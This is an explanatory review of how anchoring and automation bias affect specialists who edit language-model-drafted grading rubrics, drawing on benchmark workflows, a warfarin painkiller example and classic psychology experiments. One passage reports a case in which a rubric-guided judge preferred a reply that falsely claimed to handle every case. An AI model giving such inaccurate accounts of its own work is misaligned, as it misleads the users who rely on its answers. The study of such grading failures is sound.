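# Anchoring and automation bias when specialists edit machine-drafted evaluation criteria

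## How specialists come to edit machine-drafted criteria, and what can go wrong

Anchoring and automation bias are two ways a machine's suggestion can distort the judgement of the person reviewing it. They matter because many AI projects now have a language model draft criteria for grading answers and a specialist, such as a doctor or lawyer, correct them. The corrected criteria determine which answers count as good, so any flaw the specialist misses affects every grade that follows.

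### Rubrics as grades and as rewards

A list of this kind is a rubric, a term that comes from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing what a model produces. Each item is a criterion, which a grader can usually mark as met or not met. Projects write rubrics for open-ended questions, such as a worried patient's, which have many good answers and no answer key.

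Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, a system that generates rubrics automatically, set out the usual arithmetic. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$. A second language model, the verifier, reads the answer and returns $v_k = 1$ if the answer meets the criterion and $v_k = 0$ if it does not. When all the weights are positive, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

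So an answer that meets criteria worth 6 points out of 10 scores 60%.

The same score can train a model. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a small model write 16 answers to each question. A judge model scored the answers with that question's rubric, and the training algorithm then adjusted the small model towards answers that scored well. They tried two ways of scoring, the weighted sum and a single overall rating from a judge that saw the whole rubric. The overall rating did somewhat better. A mistake in a rubric is worse in training than in a test, because the model learns the mistake rather than just getting an inaccurate score.

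### Why specialists edit instead of writing

Good rubrics require subject experts, whose time is the limiting factor. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for testing models. *ProfBench* (2025) has only 80 tasks, but each took its expert 10 to 20 hours, including writing the question and marking sample answers. The organisers banned language models at every stage. For *LexRubric* (2026), legal experts wrote reference answers and rubrics for 872 questions at a cost of about 154,000 dollars.

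Short rubrics cost much less. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), clinicians' rubrics had a median of five criteria. An accepted rubric took 17.7 minutes of a clinician's time on average, worth about $29.50, while a language model produced one for 2 cents.

With a gap that wide, the obvious compromise is to have the model write a draft and the specialist correct it. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve generated rubrics, which they believe still brings "enormous time-savings" over writing from scratch, without first seeing a machine draft. They give no measurement of the savings. The savings are probably real, but the remaining work can be large. In *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, six experts revised model-drafted rubrics in two rounds, and rubric development still took about 150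 hours.

### The workflow, step by step

*Xpertbench* (2026), a ByteDance benchmark of 1,346 tasks from fields such as finance, law and medicine, documents the whole procedure:

1. A professional writes a task based on real work, together with a reference answer.
2. A language model (Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro) receives both and drafts a rubric.
3. The same professional, or another expert, develops the draft into detailed criteria, mostly 15 to 40 of them. Each must state one requirement that a grader can mark true or false. The expert also labels each criterion Essential, Important or Optional and gives it a weight from 1 to 10.
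4. A second expert in the field examines every criterion for factual validity, clarity, atomicity (one requirement per criterion) and weight, and returns the faulty ones until no issues remain.
5. Senior experts spot-check about 30% of the tasks.

The expert in step 3 starts from the draft, though a project could instead ask for the expert's own list first. Experts who wrote the reference answer have some protection because they have already worked through the problem, but those who join only at step 3 do not. Step 4 checks the listed criteria thoroughly, but its named checks don't include a search for missing ones. Other projects do include that search. *OfficeTown* (2026), for which 71 experts reviewed tasks and criteria, has completeness as a separate heading in its rubric review.

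The machine's role in drafting the criteria is easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues classify XpertBench under "human expert construction", alongside benchmarks whose experts worked without any model.

### Two biases and two kinds of error

Anchoring means that a person's final judgement stays too close to a value or text they saw first. Automation bias means that a person relies on a machine's output instead of checking it themselves, and so misses its errors. A specialist who anchors may work hard on a draft and still end up near it, so the finished rubric can look identical to one produced under automation bias.

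Psychologists divide the mistakes by what the machine did wrong. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it, and commission errors, where people follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In one experiment, 80 students did simulated flying tasks with or without a monitoring aid. The aid gave no alert for six events that needed a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the aid, unlike their gauges, was not always right.

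When editing a drafted rubric, a reviewer makes an error of commission by leaving in a wrong item and an error of omission by not adding a missing one. Omissions reduce coverage, the share of important criteria that the final rubric includes.

### An example: a painkiller for a patient on a blood thinner

Suppose a patient writes that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks what she can take for a sore knee. A model drafts four criteria for grading replies, with invented but plausible weights:

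- Recommends ibuprofen for the pain (4 points)
- Explains that warfarin makes bleeding more likely (2 points)
- Tells her to check with a doctor or pharmacist before taking a new medicine (3 points)
- Tells her to use the lowest dose that controls the pain (1 point)

The first criterion is dangerous. The NHS page *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements* tells patients not to take ibuprofen with warfarin unless a doctor has agreed, because the combination raises the chance of bleeding. *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving Direct Oral Anticoagulants* cites a Danish cohort of 51,794 patients on anticoagulants, in which use of ibuprofen-type painkillers was associated with roughly twice the rate of gastrointestinal bleeding.

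The draft also lacks a criterion for asking about liver problems and heavy drinking. Paracetamol is the safer choice with warfarin, at the lowest dose that works, but it does not suit everyone. The NHS's *Paracetamol for adults* lists liver conditions, alcohol dependence and binge drinking among the reasons it may be unsuitable, and Ireland's HSE, in *Paracetamol dosing for adult patients under 50 kg*, asks patients to tell their healthcare provider about liver problems or regular heavy drinking. A careful responder would therefore ask about both before suggesting paracetamol. In this example, the missing criterion is worth 4 points.

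Reply A recommends ibuprofen at the lowest dose that works and tells her to check with a pharmacist first. Reply B explains the bleeding risk, warns her not to take ibuprofen unless her doctor agrees, suggests paracetamol at the lowest dose that works, and also tells her to check with a pharmacist. Neither reply asks about her liver or her drinking. To correct the first criterion, the specialist rewrites it to require a warning against taking ibuprofen without a doctor's agreement and leaves it worth 4 points.

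| State of the rubric | Reply A (ibuprofen) | Reply B (paracetamol) |
|---|---|---|
| Draft as it stands | 8/10 = 80% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Gap filled, ibuprofen criterion left in | 8/14 = 57% | 6/14 = 43% |
| Ibuprofen criterion corrected, gap left | 4/10 = 40% | 10/10 = 100% |
| Both repaired | 4/14 = 29% | 10/14 = 71% |

The wrong criterion ranks the dangerous reply first. The effect of the gap is less obvious. Once the specialist has corrected the ibuprofen line, Reply B gets full marks even though it didn't ask the question. A third reply that did ask would also get 100%, so a model in training would gain nothing by asking.

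The ibuprofen line is also much easier to catch, because a doctor can read it and disagree. The liver question is missing from the draft, so to notice the gap the doctor has to work out independently what a good reply needs and then compare. After the ibuprofen correction, every remaining line is true, so a second reviewer who goes line by line will approve the list.

Experiments with other aids do not settle this argument about rubrics. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions more often than they missed events the aid had not flagged. But the students could see those events on their gauges and map, while a rubric editor has no similar display for what a rubric lacks. One way to find missing criteria is to examine an answer instead of the list. In *Rubricon*, a model writes an answer that satisfies every current criterion, and a separate model, which sees the question and the answer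 but not the rubric, looks for what is still missing. Reply B, which scored 100%, would be a good candidate for this check.

Machine drafts do have gaps like this one. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics generated by five automatic methods with rubrics that human annotators wrote from the instructions alone. The generated rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. One user wanted code to convert database queries from one system to another "to handle all the cases", which is impossible. The human rubric required an answer to admit this. The generated rubric instead required particular software libraries, and the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to be complete. Another user asked what 120,000 would come to in savings over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The generated rubric led the judge to reject the reply that asked for the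 rate and accept one that assumed 3%. In both cases, as with the liver question, the draft lacked a criterion for asking for missing information or admitting a limitation.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 54% to 76% of the generated items matched no human criterion. They call this the hallucination rate, which is too harsh a name. Their human rubrics were short by design, with only the 2 to 10 items kept after annotators reconciled their lists, so a sensible extra item counts as a hallucination. In *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of software documentation, generated rubrics were also longer than those the software's maintainers wrote, and many of the extra criteria identified valid, if sometimes minor, improvements. The models in the RubricBench experiments, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, are also behind the current best, so a draft made today may cover more.

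### When accepting the draft is right

A specialist can be right to leave a good draft unedited, at least if drafts are judged by how well models trained with them perform. When Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical questions, generated rubrics led to a score of 35.9% on held-out HealthBench questions, compared with 34.8% for human-written rubrics. The model that generated the rubrics had reference answers, and the score fell to 32.0% when it did not.

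A reviewer is justified in accepting a draft that is right if they have grounds for thinking so, but not in accepting a wrong draft when checking would have revealed the error. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) show that relying on a system can help or harm. They gave 120 medical students simulated prescribing tasks, each with one real error to find. Without computer alerts, students missed the error in 49.1% of scenarios. With correct alerts, they missed it in 8.3%. When the system flagged a safe drug instead of the real error, they missed the error in 77.8%, although they had a drug reference and had been instructed to double-check.

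The number of changes a reviewer makes cannot, by itself, reveal a bias. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (2025), developers who refined model-drafted rubrics for judging software fixes never needed to rewrite a draft completely. The drafts may have been sound, or the developers may have anchored on them, and either would have left much the same record of edits. To tell these apart, someone has to know what is wrong with the draft before the reviewer sees it.

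### What kinds of evidence exist

The cleanest experiment would give some specialists a flawed draft, have others write from scratch, and compare the final rubrics for wrong criteria and coverage. Few such tests on rubrics appear to exist. Shah and colleagues let clinicians start from either an empty rubric or a pre-filled one, but did not report results separately for the two. Even a separate comparison could mislead if clinicians chose the pre-filled version for particular kinds of case. *iRULER* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 participants created better rubrics with an AI tool than with baseline systems. But these were users' own rubrics for revising writing, a quite different task from a physician correcting machine-drafted clinical criteria.

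Most of the evidence therefore comes from related tasks. Experiments in which experts build topic lists with and without a machine draft are most relevant to coverage. Correcting pre-labels (labels that a model suggests before the human decides) is closer to the ibuprofen line, since annotators already have every item in front of them. In studies of clinicians, researchers can plant known flaws in a draft and measure the detection rate, the share of real flaws that reviewers find. Rubric projects and clinical note systems mostly record an edit rate, the share of the drafted items or text that people change. Those records come from real work, but they usually lack an independent count of the flaws in the draft.

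## Why a displayed list narrows what people think of: psychological theory and experiments

Psychologists were testing how seeing a number or a list changes people's answers long before language models were used to draft text. Most of their participants were students, and none edited a rubric. But the experiments, unlike most rubric projects, included a comparison group that answered the same question without seeing the number or list.

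### Anchoring on a number

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate percentages, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each question, participants watched a wheel of fortune spin to give a number between 0 and 100, so they could see that the number was arbitrary. They said whether the true figure was higher or lower, then moved up or down from the number to their own estimate. On the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

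People can also anchor on a number they worked out themselves. Two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. One group saw the numbers in descending order, starting with 8 × 7 × 6, and the other saw them in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one. The correct answer is 40,320.

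Tversky and Kahneman attribute anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from the first value, move towards what seems right, and stop too soon. This fits the multiplication task well, since five seconds allows only a few steps. It fits the wheel task less well, because people who stop early to save effort should adjust further when paid for accuracy, and payment did not reduce the effect.

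Strack and Mussweiler proposed a rival explanation, selective accessibility, in the 1990s. The question "is it more or less than 65%?" leads people to consider whether the answer might be about 65%. They then think of facts that fit a high figure, for instance that Africa has dozens of countries, and base their estimates on those facts. In this account, the error comes from relying on a skewed sample of what they know, not from stopping too soon, so it can occur even when they reason carefully. Both processes may well operate, in different tasks or in the same one.

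### When the anchor is a list

Applying these theories to a rubric's list of criteria is an analogy, because a number can only be too high or too low, whereas a list can be wrong in many ways at once. The theories apply directly to the weights, which are numbers. In the warfarin example, the specialist rewrote the ibuprofen criterion as a warning but left it worth 4 points, when someone writing from scratch might have given the warning 8.

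If insufficient adjustment is the main problem, a reviewer edits the draft only until it looks acceptable, so the final rubric stays close to the draft in length, wording and weights. More time or a stronger reason to care should then lead to more corrections.

Selective accessibility instead predicts that a criterion about bleeding will bring other facts about bleeding to mind, so the reviewer may add several good criteria on that subject without ever thinking of the patient's liver. Extra time would help less, because the reviewer would spend much of it on the same subjects. Thinking about the patient's question before opening the draft should help more.

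Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments compared producing values with judging supplied ones, which is similar to the difference between writing and reviewing. One group produced values for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. They chose each value so that they thought the odds were 9 to 1 that the true figure lay on a particular side of it. A second group saw the first group's median values and judged the odds themselves, giving a median answer of only 3 to 1. Events that the first group considered 10% likely happened 24% of the time, while events that the second group considered 34% likely, on average, happened 26% of the time. The people judging supplied values were too cautious, but they were closer to the truth than the people who produced them, so a supplied starting point can sometimes improve an answer.

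### The car that will not start

The classic experiments closest to a rubric with a missing criterion used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can fail into branches. The tree in Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), *Fault Trees*, a reprint of a 1978 paper, showed why a car might not start. Its seven main branches were battery charge, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and "all other problems". Most branches listed specific causes.

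Participants imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch of a tree. Some saw the full tree, while others saw a pruned tree from which the experimenters had removed three branches. The pruned tree still had "all other problems", so participants should have counted the cases from the missing branches there.

Students who saw the full tree put about 8 cases in 100 under "all other problems". For students whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches, that number should have risen to about 47, but it rose only to 14. They assigned the remaining cases to the branches still shown.

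The experimenters repeated the test with professional mechanics, who did better, but their figure for "all other problems" was still only about half of what it should have been. Expertise seems to reduce the effect without removing it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't allow fully for the missing branches.

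Adding detail to the tree had little effect on people's estimates. Splitting one branch into two had a larger effect, because people judged the same causes to be more important when they were split across two branches. Projects that require atomic criteria, with one requirement each, encourage this kind of splitting. If a drafting model breaks a minor formatting requirement into four criteria, a reviewer may come to think formatting is central to a good answer.

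Unlike rubric editors, participants in the fault-tree task only estimated how much the tree left out and were not asked to add the missing branches. The result is therefore about overrating how complete a list is. A rubric editor who overrates the draft has no reason to look for gaps, but one who does look might find them.

### Why the missing causes did not count

Later researchers questioned whether the participants had failed to think of the missing causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, examined three explanations, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility. To distinguish them, they varied how credible a cover story was and had people generate causes of a fault as a separate task.

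The original explanation, availability, is that causes missing from the page don't come to mind. The ambiguity explanation is that the branch labels are loose enough to cover the missing causes. For example, a mechanic who sees no ignition branch might put a bad spark plug under "other engine problems", which makes the estimate for "all other problems" too low even though the mechanic has forgotten nothing. The credibility explanation is that participants trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything common, so they infer that anything missing is rare.

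These explanations have different consequences for a rubric. If availability is responsible, the specialist never thinks of the liver question, and the rubric omits it. If ambiguity is responsible, the specialist thinks of the question but assumes it is covered by a broad criterion such as "gives safe advice about painkillers". Leaving it out would be harmless if the specialist did the grading, but the grader is usually a language model that has only the words of the criterion, and it may pass a reply that never asks about the liver. The credibility explanation is close to automation bias, since the specialist relies on the source of the list. How reasonable that is depends on how good the source's lists usually are.

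The fault-tree estimates alone can't distinguish between the three explanations, because all three would lead people to underestimate "all other problems". Experiments that ask people to produce answers test the explanations more directly.

### Survey questions and memory for lists

Schuman and Scott asked Americans in 1987 to name the most important problem facing the country. One group answered in their own words. A second group chose from four problems that people rarely name unprompted: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. The question explicitly allowed this group to name a different problem. About 2% of the first group named one of the four problems, compared with 60% of the second group.

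This effect is strong, and permission to add an answer did not prevent it. An "add criterion" button in a rubric interface gives much the same permission. However, a survey question about the most important problem has no correct answer, and some respondents may have seen "quality of public schools" and sincerely decided that it mattered more than whatever they would have said. Schuman and Scott also deliberately chose rare answers, while a model drafting a rubric will usually include many of the obvious points.

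In work Slamecka published in 1968, people studied a list of words and then tried to recall it. Those who were given a few of the words as a reminder recalled fewer of the remaining words than those who were given none. Psychologists call this part-list cueing.

There are competing explanations for why seeing some words from a list makes the others harder to recall. One is that the displayed words keep coming back to mind and block the others. Another is that people recall a list in their own order, and the displayed words disrupt it. If disruption is the cause, removing the displayed words should restore much of the memory. A reviewer could then recover forgotten ideas by closing the draft for a few minutes and making notes on a blank page.

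Part-list cueing experiments test memory for a fixed set of words that people have just studied. A physician thinking about warfarin draws on years of organised knowledge and can work out a criterion from principles instead of recalling it, so the effect is probably not the same size for experts. The experiments still give a reason to doubt that a partial list will remind an expert of the rest.

### Relying on the machine

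Everything so far would apply equally to a list written by a colleague, but automation bias depends on the list coming from a machine, or at least on the reviewer's beliefs about that machine. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who published the simulated flying experiment in 1999, explain that people use the aid as a shortcut instead of searching for information themselves. This would account for errors of both omission and commission.

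Complacency, a related idea from research on pilots and other operators who monitor automatic systems, means checking a system too little to notice when it fails. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias in 2010 and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Both problems affect experts as well as novices, and neither simple practice nor instructions reliably remove them.

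Parasuraman and Manzey discuss failures of attention in which people looked at the relevant information but did not take it in. In the same way, a specialist could open every criterion, spend a plausible amount of time on each and still approve a wrong one. The project's records would look like those of a careful review.

Automation bias and anchoring need different remedies. Information about the model's error rate might change the behaviour of a specialist who approves the ibuprofen line because the model is usually right. It would do little for a specialist who distrusts the model but, after reading its four criteria, can think only of the subjects they cover.

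### The case for showing a list

People who write from scratch also leave out things they know. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down all the objectives relevant to an important decision of their own. The students then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked those that mattered to them, and matched the ticked objectives to the ones they had already written. Any ticked objective without a match counted as one they had missed.

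| Decision | Participants analysed | Relevant objectives they had written | Relevant objectives they had missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA course (full-time students) | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing an MBA course (executive students) | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In all three studies, the average student missed more than half. The internship group did no better than the others, even though they were choosing real internships and had a week to think, a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people.

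The students considered the missed objectives important. The executive students ranked their ten most important objectives about a week after the first session, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had written. Of these students, 35% gave first place to an objective they had missed. In the internship study, students rated the objectives they had written at 7.4 out of 9 for importance and the missed ones at 6.8.

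Laziness doesn't explain the gaps well. If it did, students who wrote the fewest objectives should have found the most new ones on the master list, but Bond and colleagues found no such pattern in the first study. They also think their figures understate how much the students missed, because the students were generous in matching their own objectives to the list. One student counted "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as the same objective as a chance to interact with senior managers.

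The survey experiment suggests that people readily accept an option once someone offers it, so some of the "missed" objectives may have become important to the students only when they saw them. To check that students were paying attention, the researchers added an invented objective, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings. It scored only 2.9, so students were not rating everything highly, but they might have rated a more plausible invented objective higher. The true shortfall is probably smaller than the table suggests, though still large.

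The order of events matters even more, because the students wrote their own objectives before seeing the master list, while a specialist who edits a machine draft sees the list first. These experiments are therefore good evidence for showing specialists a list at some point, but weak evidence for showing it at the start. The master lists were also designed to be thorough, so a specialist whose draft has four criteria gets far fewer reminders than the students did.

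In a follow-up study, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) divided new MBA students into three groups and asked them to list objectives for choosing a course. One group had only blank lines. Another had four examples at the top of the page, three of them about reputation or ranking. The last group had category headings, such as "personal costs" and "professional benefits", with blank lines beneath. The analysis covered 158 students.

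Students with blank lines listed 9.2 objectives on average, and students with category headings listed 12.7. Students given four examples listed 12.2, including those examples. The researchers adjusted this to 10.45 by removing the examples that students would probably not have thought of themselves, and the adjusted average was not significantly different from the blank-line average. So there was no clear sign of the reduction that part-list cueing would suggest, or of an increase. These counts don't measure whether the additions stayed close to the examples, as selective accessibility predicts.

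The headings may have worked because people think too narrowly when they write alone. When Bond and colleagues asked another 78 students why they had missed objectives for choosing a poster, 49% gave reasons such as concentrating on only a few aspects, and 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough. The researchers also sorted the objectives from the 2008 studies into four categories. In the MBA study, students wrote 2.60 objectives in their top category, where an even spread would have given 1.84, and 0.58 in their bottom category, where it would have given 1.36. Some of this gap arises because the researchers ranked each student's categories by the number of objectives written, so the top category would tend to beat the average even if students wrote objectives at random. The students' explanations also suggest narrow thinking, but people are not always good judges of why they forgot something.

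Specialists can also think too narrowly when they start from a blank page. One who has a recent bleeding case in mind, for example, may write six criteria about bleeding. Whether a machine draft makes coverage worse depends on whether it brings more subjects to mind than it causes the specialist to overlook, which will vary with the draft.

### When light checking is sensible

Checking takes time, and when a draft is good, most checks find nothing. Neville Moray, who studied how people monitor machines, argued that researchers should call an operator complacent only if the operator checks less often than an ideal observer would. Missing a flaw does not prove complacency, because even an ideal observer checks only intermittently and will miss some.

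If the miss rates in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues held for any mixture of correct and wrong alerts, students would miss fewer errors with the system than without it as long as it was right more than about 41% of the time. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but real prescribing errors vary in severity.

A simple rule describes when a check is worth making. Let $p$ be the chance that an item is flawed, $d$ the chance that a check finds the flaw, $L$ the cost of letting the flaw through and $c$ the cost of the check. Checking pays when

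$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Clinician time in the project by Shah and colleagues cost about $1.67 a minute, so a two-minute check of one criterion costs about $3.33. If 5% of drafted criteria are wrong and a check catches 80% of those, checking is worthwhile when a wrong criterion would cost the project more than about $83. If only 0.5% are wrong, the threshold rises to about $830, and a quick read may be the better choice.

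Looking for missing criteria costs more than the quick check because the specialist has to think through the whole question. Fifteen minutes would cost about $25. If half of all drafts lack an important criterion and the search finds it half the time, the search pays for itself when finding a missing criterion is worth at least $100. The flaw rates here are invented, but they show that the slower check can be nearly as cost-effective as the quick one when gaps are common. The low coverage of generated rubrics in RubricBench suggests that gaps may be common.

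The rule assumes that the reviewer knows $p$ and cares about $L$, and both assumptions are doubtful. Reviewers learn how reliable a model is from the flaws they notice, so someone who never searches for gaps will gradually conclude that there are none. Reviewers also spend their own time on the check, while a bad rubric harms the project.

People also overestimate the chance that a whole list is correct when each item is reliable. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Bar-Hillel in which people could bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red. Most preferred this to a bet with a 50% chance of winning, although the seven draws succeed only 48% of the time. Similarly, if each of 20 criteria is 97% likely to be correct and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is only 54%. A reviewer who rightly believes that each criterion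 is very likely to be correct may still overestimate the chance that the rubric has no errors.

### Predictions for machine-drafted criteria

The theories all predict that a draft will influence the final rubric, but they differ on where the damage should appear and what should reduce it. The later evidence can test these differences.

- If displayed items block or steer thought, people who start from a machine draft should add criteria mainly on subjects that the draft already covers, and should miss whole subjects that people writing from scratch include. If the reminding effect is stronger, their lists should cover more. Experiments on expert topic lists made with and without a model bear on this most directly.
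- Reviewers should find planted errors in the displayed criteria more often than they notice missing ones. Writing even a short list before seeing the draft should narrow that difference.
- Under insufficient adjustment, extra time should lead to more corrections of every kind. Under selective accessibility it should help with wrong criteria and do much less for missing subjects. Experiments that vary time pressure can partly separate the two.
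- Complacency and the cost-of-checking account both predict that the detection rate will fall as drafts improve and flaws become rarer. They part company when the stakes rise. A reviewer who is economising sensibly should then check harder, while a complacent one may not.
- Telling reviewers that a colleague wrote the draft should change how many flaws they accept if automation bias is the cause. It should make little difference to anchoring or part-list cueing, which depend on what the list contains.
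- Specialists should do better than novices but still miss some flaws, as the mechanics did.

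## Experiments comparing lists written from scratch with lists built on a machine draft

In two small experiments, some experts built a list of topics from scratch while others started from a language model's draft. This work resembles writing a rubric, since a specialist reads some material, decides what matters in it, and has to notice what the draft lacks. In a larger project that came closer to grading, assessors either edited machine-drafted lists of the facts that a good answer should contain or wrote their own.

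### Two experiments on topic lists

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, recruited four experts in international policy, one of them a specialist on India, to identify topics in hour-long interviews with people who help shape India's AI policy. GPT-4 generated a list of 22 topics with definitions from four of the interviews. Two experts received this list, along with transcripts in which the model had labelled each paragraph with topics. The other two received plain transcripts. Each expert read two of the four interviews and wrote a list alone. Each pair then agreed on a joint list, and finally all four experts discussed both lists and agreed on a single final list.

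The unaided pair finished with 27 topics and the aided pair with 12. The aided experts mostly grouped or removed the model's topics and added few of their own. The final list had 20 topics, 5 of which had no counterpart in the model's list: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia.

Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, adapted this design to school improvement plans, in which American school principals set goals and explain how they will measure progress. Six analysts, divided into three pairs, read the same 11 plans. One pair worked without the model's help. Another received a list of 8 topics from GPT-4o-mini. The third received the same list with a prominent warning to be "extra critical", which included an explanation of anchoring and a statement that there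 was evidence of it among people given a model's suggestions. Each pair had 30 minutes to agree on a list, and then all six analysts had an hour to agree on a final one.

| | Policy interviews (Choi and colleagues) | School plans (Akter and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per condition | 2 | 2 |
| Topics in the model's list | 22 | 8 |
| Unaided pair | 27 | 15 |
| Aided pair | 12 | 8 |
| Aided and warned pair | no such group | 11 |
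| Final list agreed by everyone | 20 | 13 |
| Final topics absent from the model's list | 5 | 5 |

In both experiments, the unaided pair's list was about twice as long as the aided pair's. List length is a poor measure of coverage, so this difference doesn't show that the aided pair's list covered much less.

### Does a shorter list cover less?

Much of the gap between 27 and 12 topics arose when the policy experts combined their lists. The unaided experts had written 14 and 21 topics, with 8 in common, and they kept all 27 distinct topics. The aided experts had written 14 and 12, with 6 in common, and they cut the 20 distinct topics to 12 during their discussion. Those cuts account for 8 of the 15 topics in the gap. Some were probably sensible, because several of the model's topics had overlapping definitions.

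Four people are also too few to rule out chance. One unaided expert and one aided expert each wrote 14 topics, so the difference between the individual lists comes mainly from the expert who wrote 21. If the draft had no effect, randomly dividing these four people into pairs would still give the unaided pair an advantage this large one time in three. People differ in how finely they divide a subject. One unaided expert worked sentence by sentence and applied specific labels, while the other read the whole document before labelling anything.

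Dividing topics more finely can make a list longer without making it more complete. In the school plans experiment, the unaided pair had separate topics for state and local assessments, while the model had a single topic for student assessment. When all six analysts met, they combined state and local assessments under one heading.

Merging can do more harm in a rubric. If a specialist combines "explains the bleeding risk" and "warns against ibuprofen" into one criterion, a grader who can only mark it met or not met cannot give partial credit to an answer that does only one. The merged rubric covers the same content but distinguishes between fewer answers.

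A better measure of coverage is the share of the final list that an earlier list contained. The model's 22 topics covered 15 of the policy experts' final 20, or 75%. Eight of those 15 matched one of the model's topics exactly, five combined several of them, and two were parts of a broader one. In the school plans experiment, the model's list covered 8 of the final 13 topics, or 62%. The aided policy experts listed 12 topics, so one-for-one matches could cover at most 12 of the final 20, but a broad topic might cover several narrower ones.

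These percentages probably overstate the model's performance, because the final lists came from the same experts, some of whom had worked from its draft. The policy experts' final definition of digital governance repeats the model's word for word. So does the school analysts' definition of behavioural goals, which the model had called "Behavioral Interventions and Supports". A topic that every expert overlooked would not appear in the final list, so omitting it could not count against the model or the experts.

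The researchers showed everyone, including the unaided policy experts, two example topics before the work began. One of them, "Startup Ecosystem Development", also appears in the model's list with the same opening definition. This may have made the two groups slightly more alike than they would otherwise have been.

The five topics missing from the model's list are better evidence than the list lengths. Choi and colleagues say the unaided pair considered all five important, which suggests, but does not prove, that the aided pair would have left them out. They also say the five came up rarely. Four of them did, applying to 6% or less of the material in the first set of interviews, but civil society advocacy applied to 16%. A rare topic can still be important, as the liver question was in the warfarin example. The experts strongly defended keeping policing and surveillance despite its low frequency.

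The model's topics were broad partly because the prompt told GPT-4 that labels "must be as generalizable as possible" and broad enough to hold future subtopics. Someone drafting a rubric could ask for specific criteria instead, or give the model better material. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics an off-the-shelf model wrote without examples shared little wording with human-written ones, and that the match improved when the researchers gave the model rubrics for similar questions. An expert who starts from a more specific draft might therefore miss less than the aided policy experts did.

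### What the warning changed

The warned pair listed more school topics than the other aided pair, but the extra topics came from the model, so the longer list doesn't show that the warning was useful.

| Pair | Topics in the list | Shared with the model's list | Not shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| Aided | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Aided and warned | 11 | 7 | 4 |

The model's list had only eight topics, so the warned pair kept all but one. They must have kept at least one of "Education" and "School Improvement Planning", both of which the full group later discarded as too broad. They also had slightly fewer topics of their own than the unwarned aided pair.

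This result doesn't show that the warning made anchoring worse, because two people who happened to like the model's list would produce the same result. The numbers also depend on what counts as a match. The aided pair had the topic "School Assessment and Achievement" where the model had "Student Assessment and Achievement", and counting such near matches could raise the pair's total.

The overlaps are also weak evidence that the unwarned pair anchored on the draft. They shared three topics with the model, while the unaided pair, who never saw its list, shared four. Akter and colleagues emphasise that the overlap was a higher percentage of the unwarned pair's list (37.5% compared with 27%), but that is because the list was shorter. A stronger sign of influence is that the unwarned pair listed only five topics that the model did not, while the unaided pair listed eleven.

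### Labelling new documents with the model's suggestions

In the second stage of both experiments, the experts applied the final topic list to new documents. This task is closer to checking individual criteria than to looking for missing ones.

In the policy experiment, each expert labelled two new interviews, one alone and one with labels the model suggested for each paragraph. Two experts began with the unaided interview and two with the aided one. On average, experts worked at 96 words a minute alone and 225 with suggestions, an increase of 133.5%. Their agreement with the model's labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44 alone and 0.72 with suggestions. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

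| Expert | Agreement with the model, alone | Agreement with the model, with suggestions | Words per minute, alone | Words per minute, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 251 | 208 |

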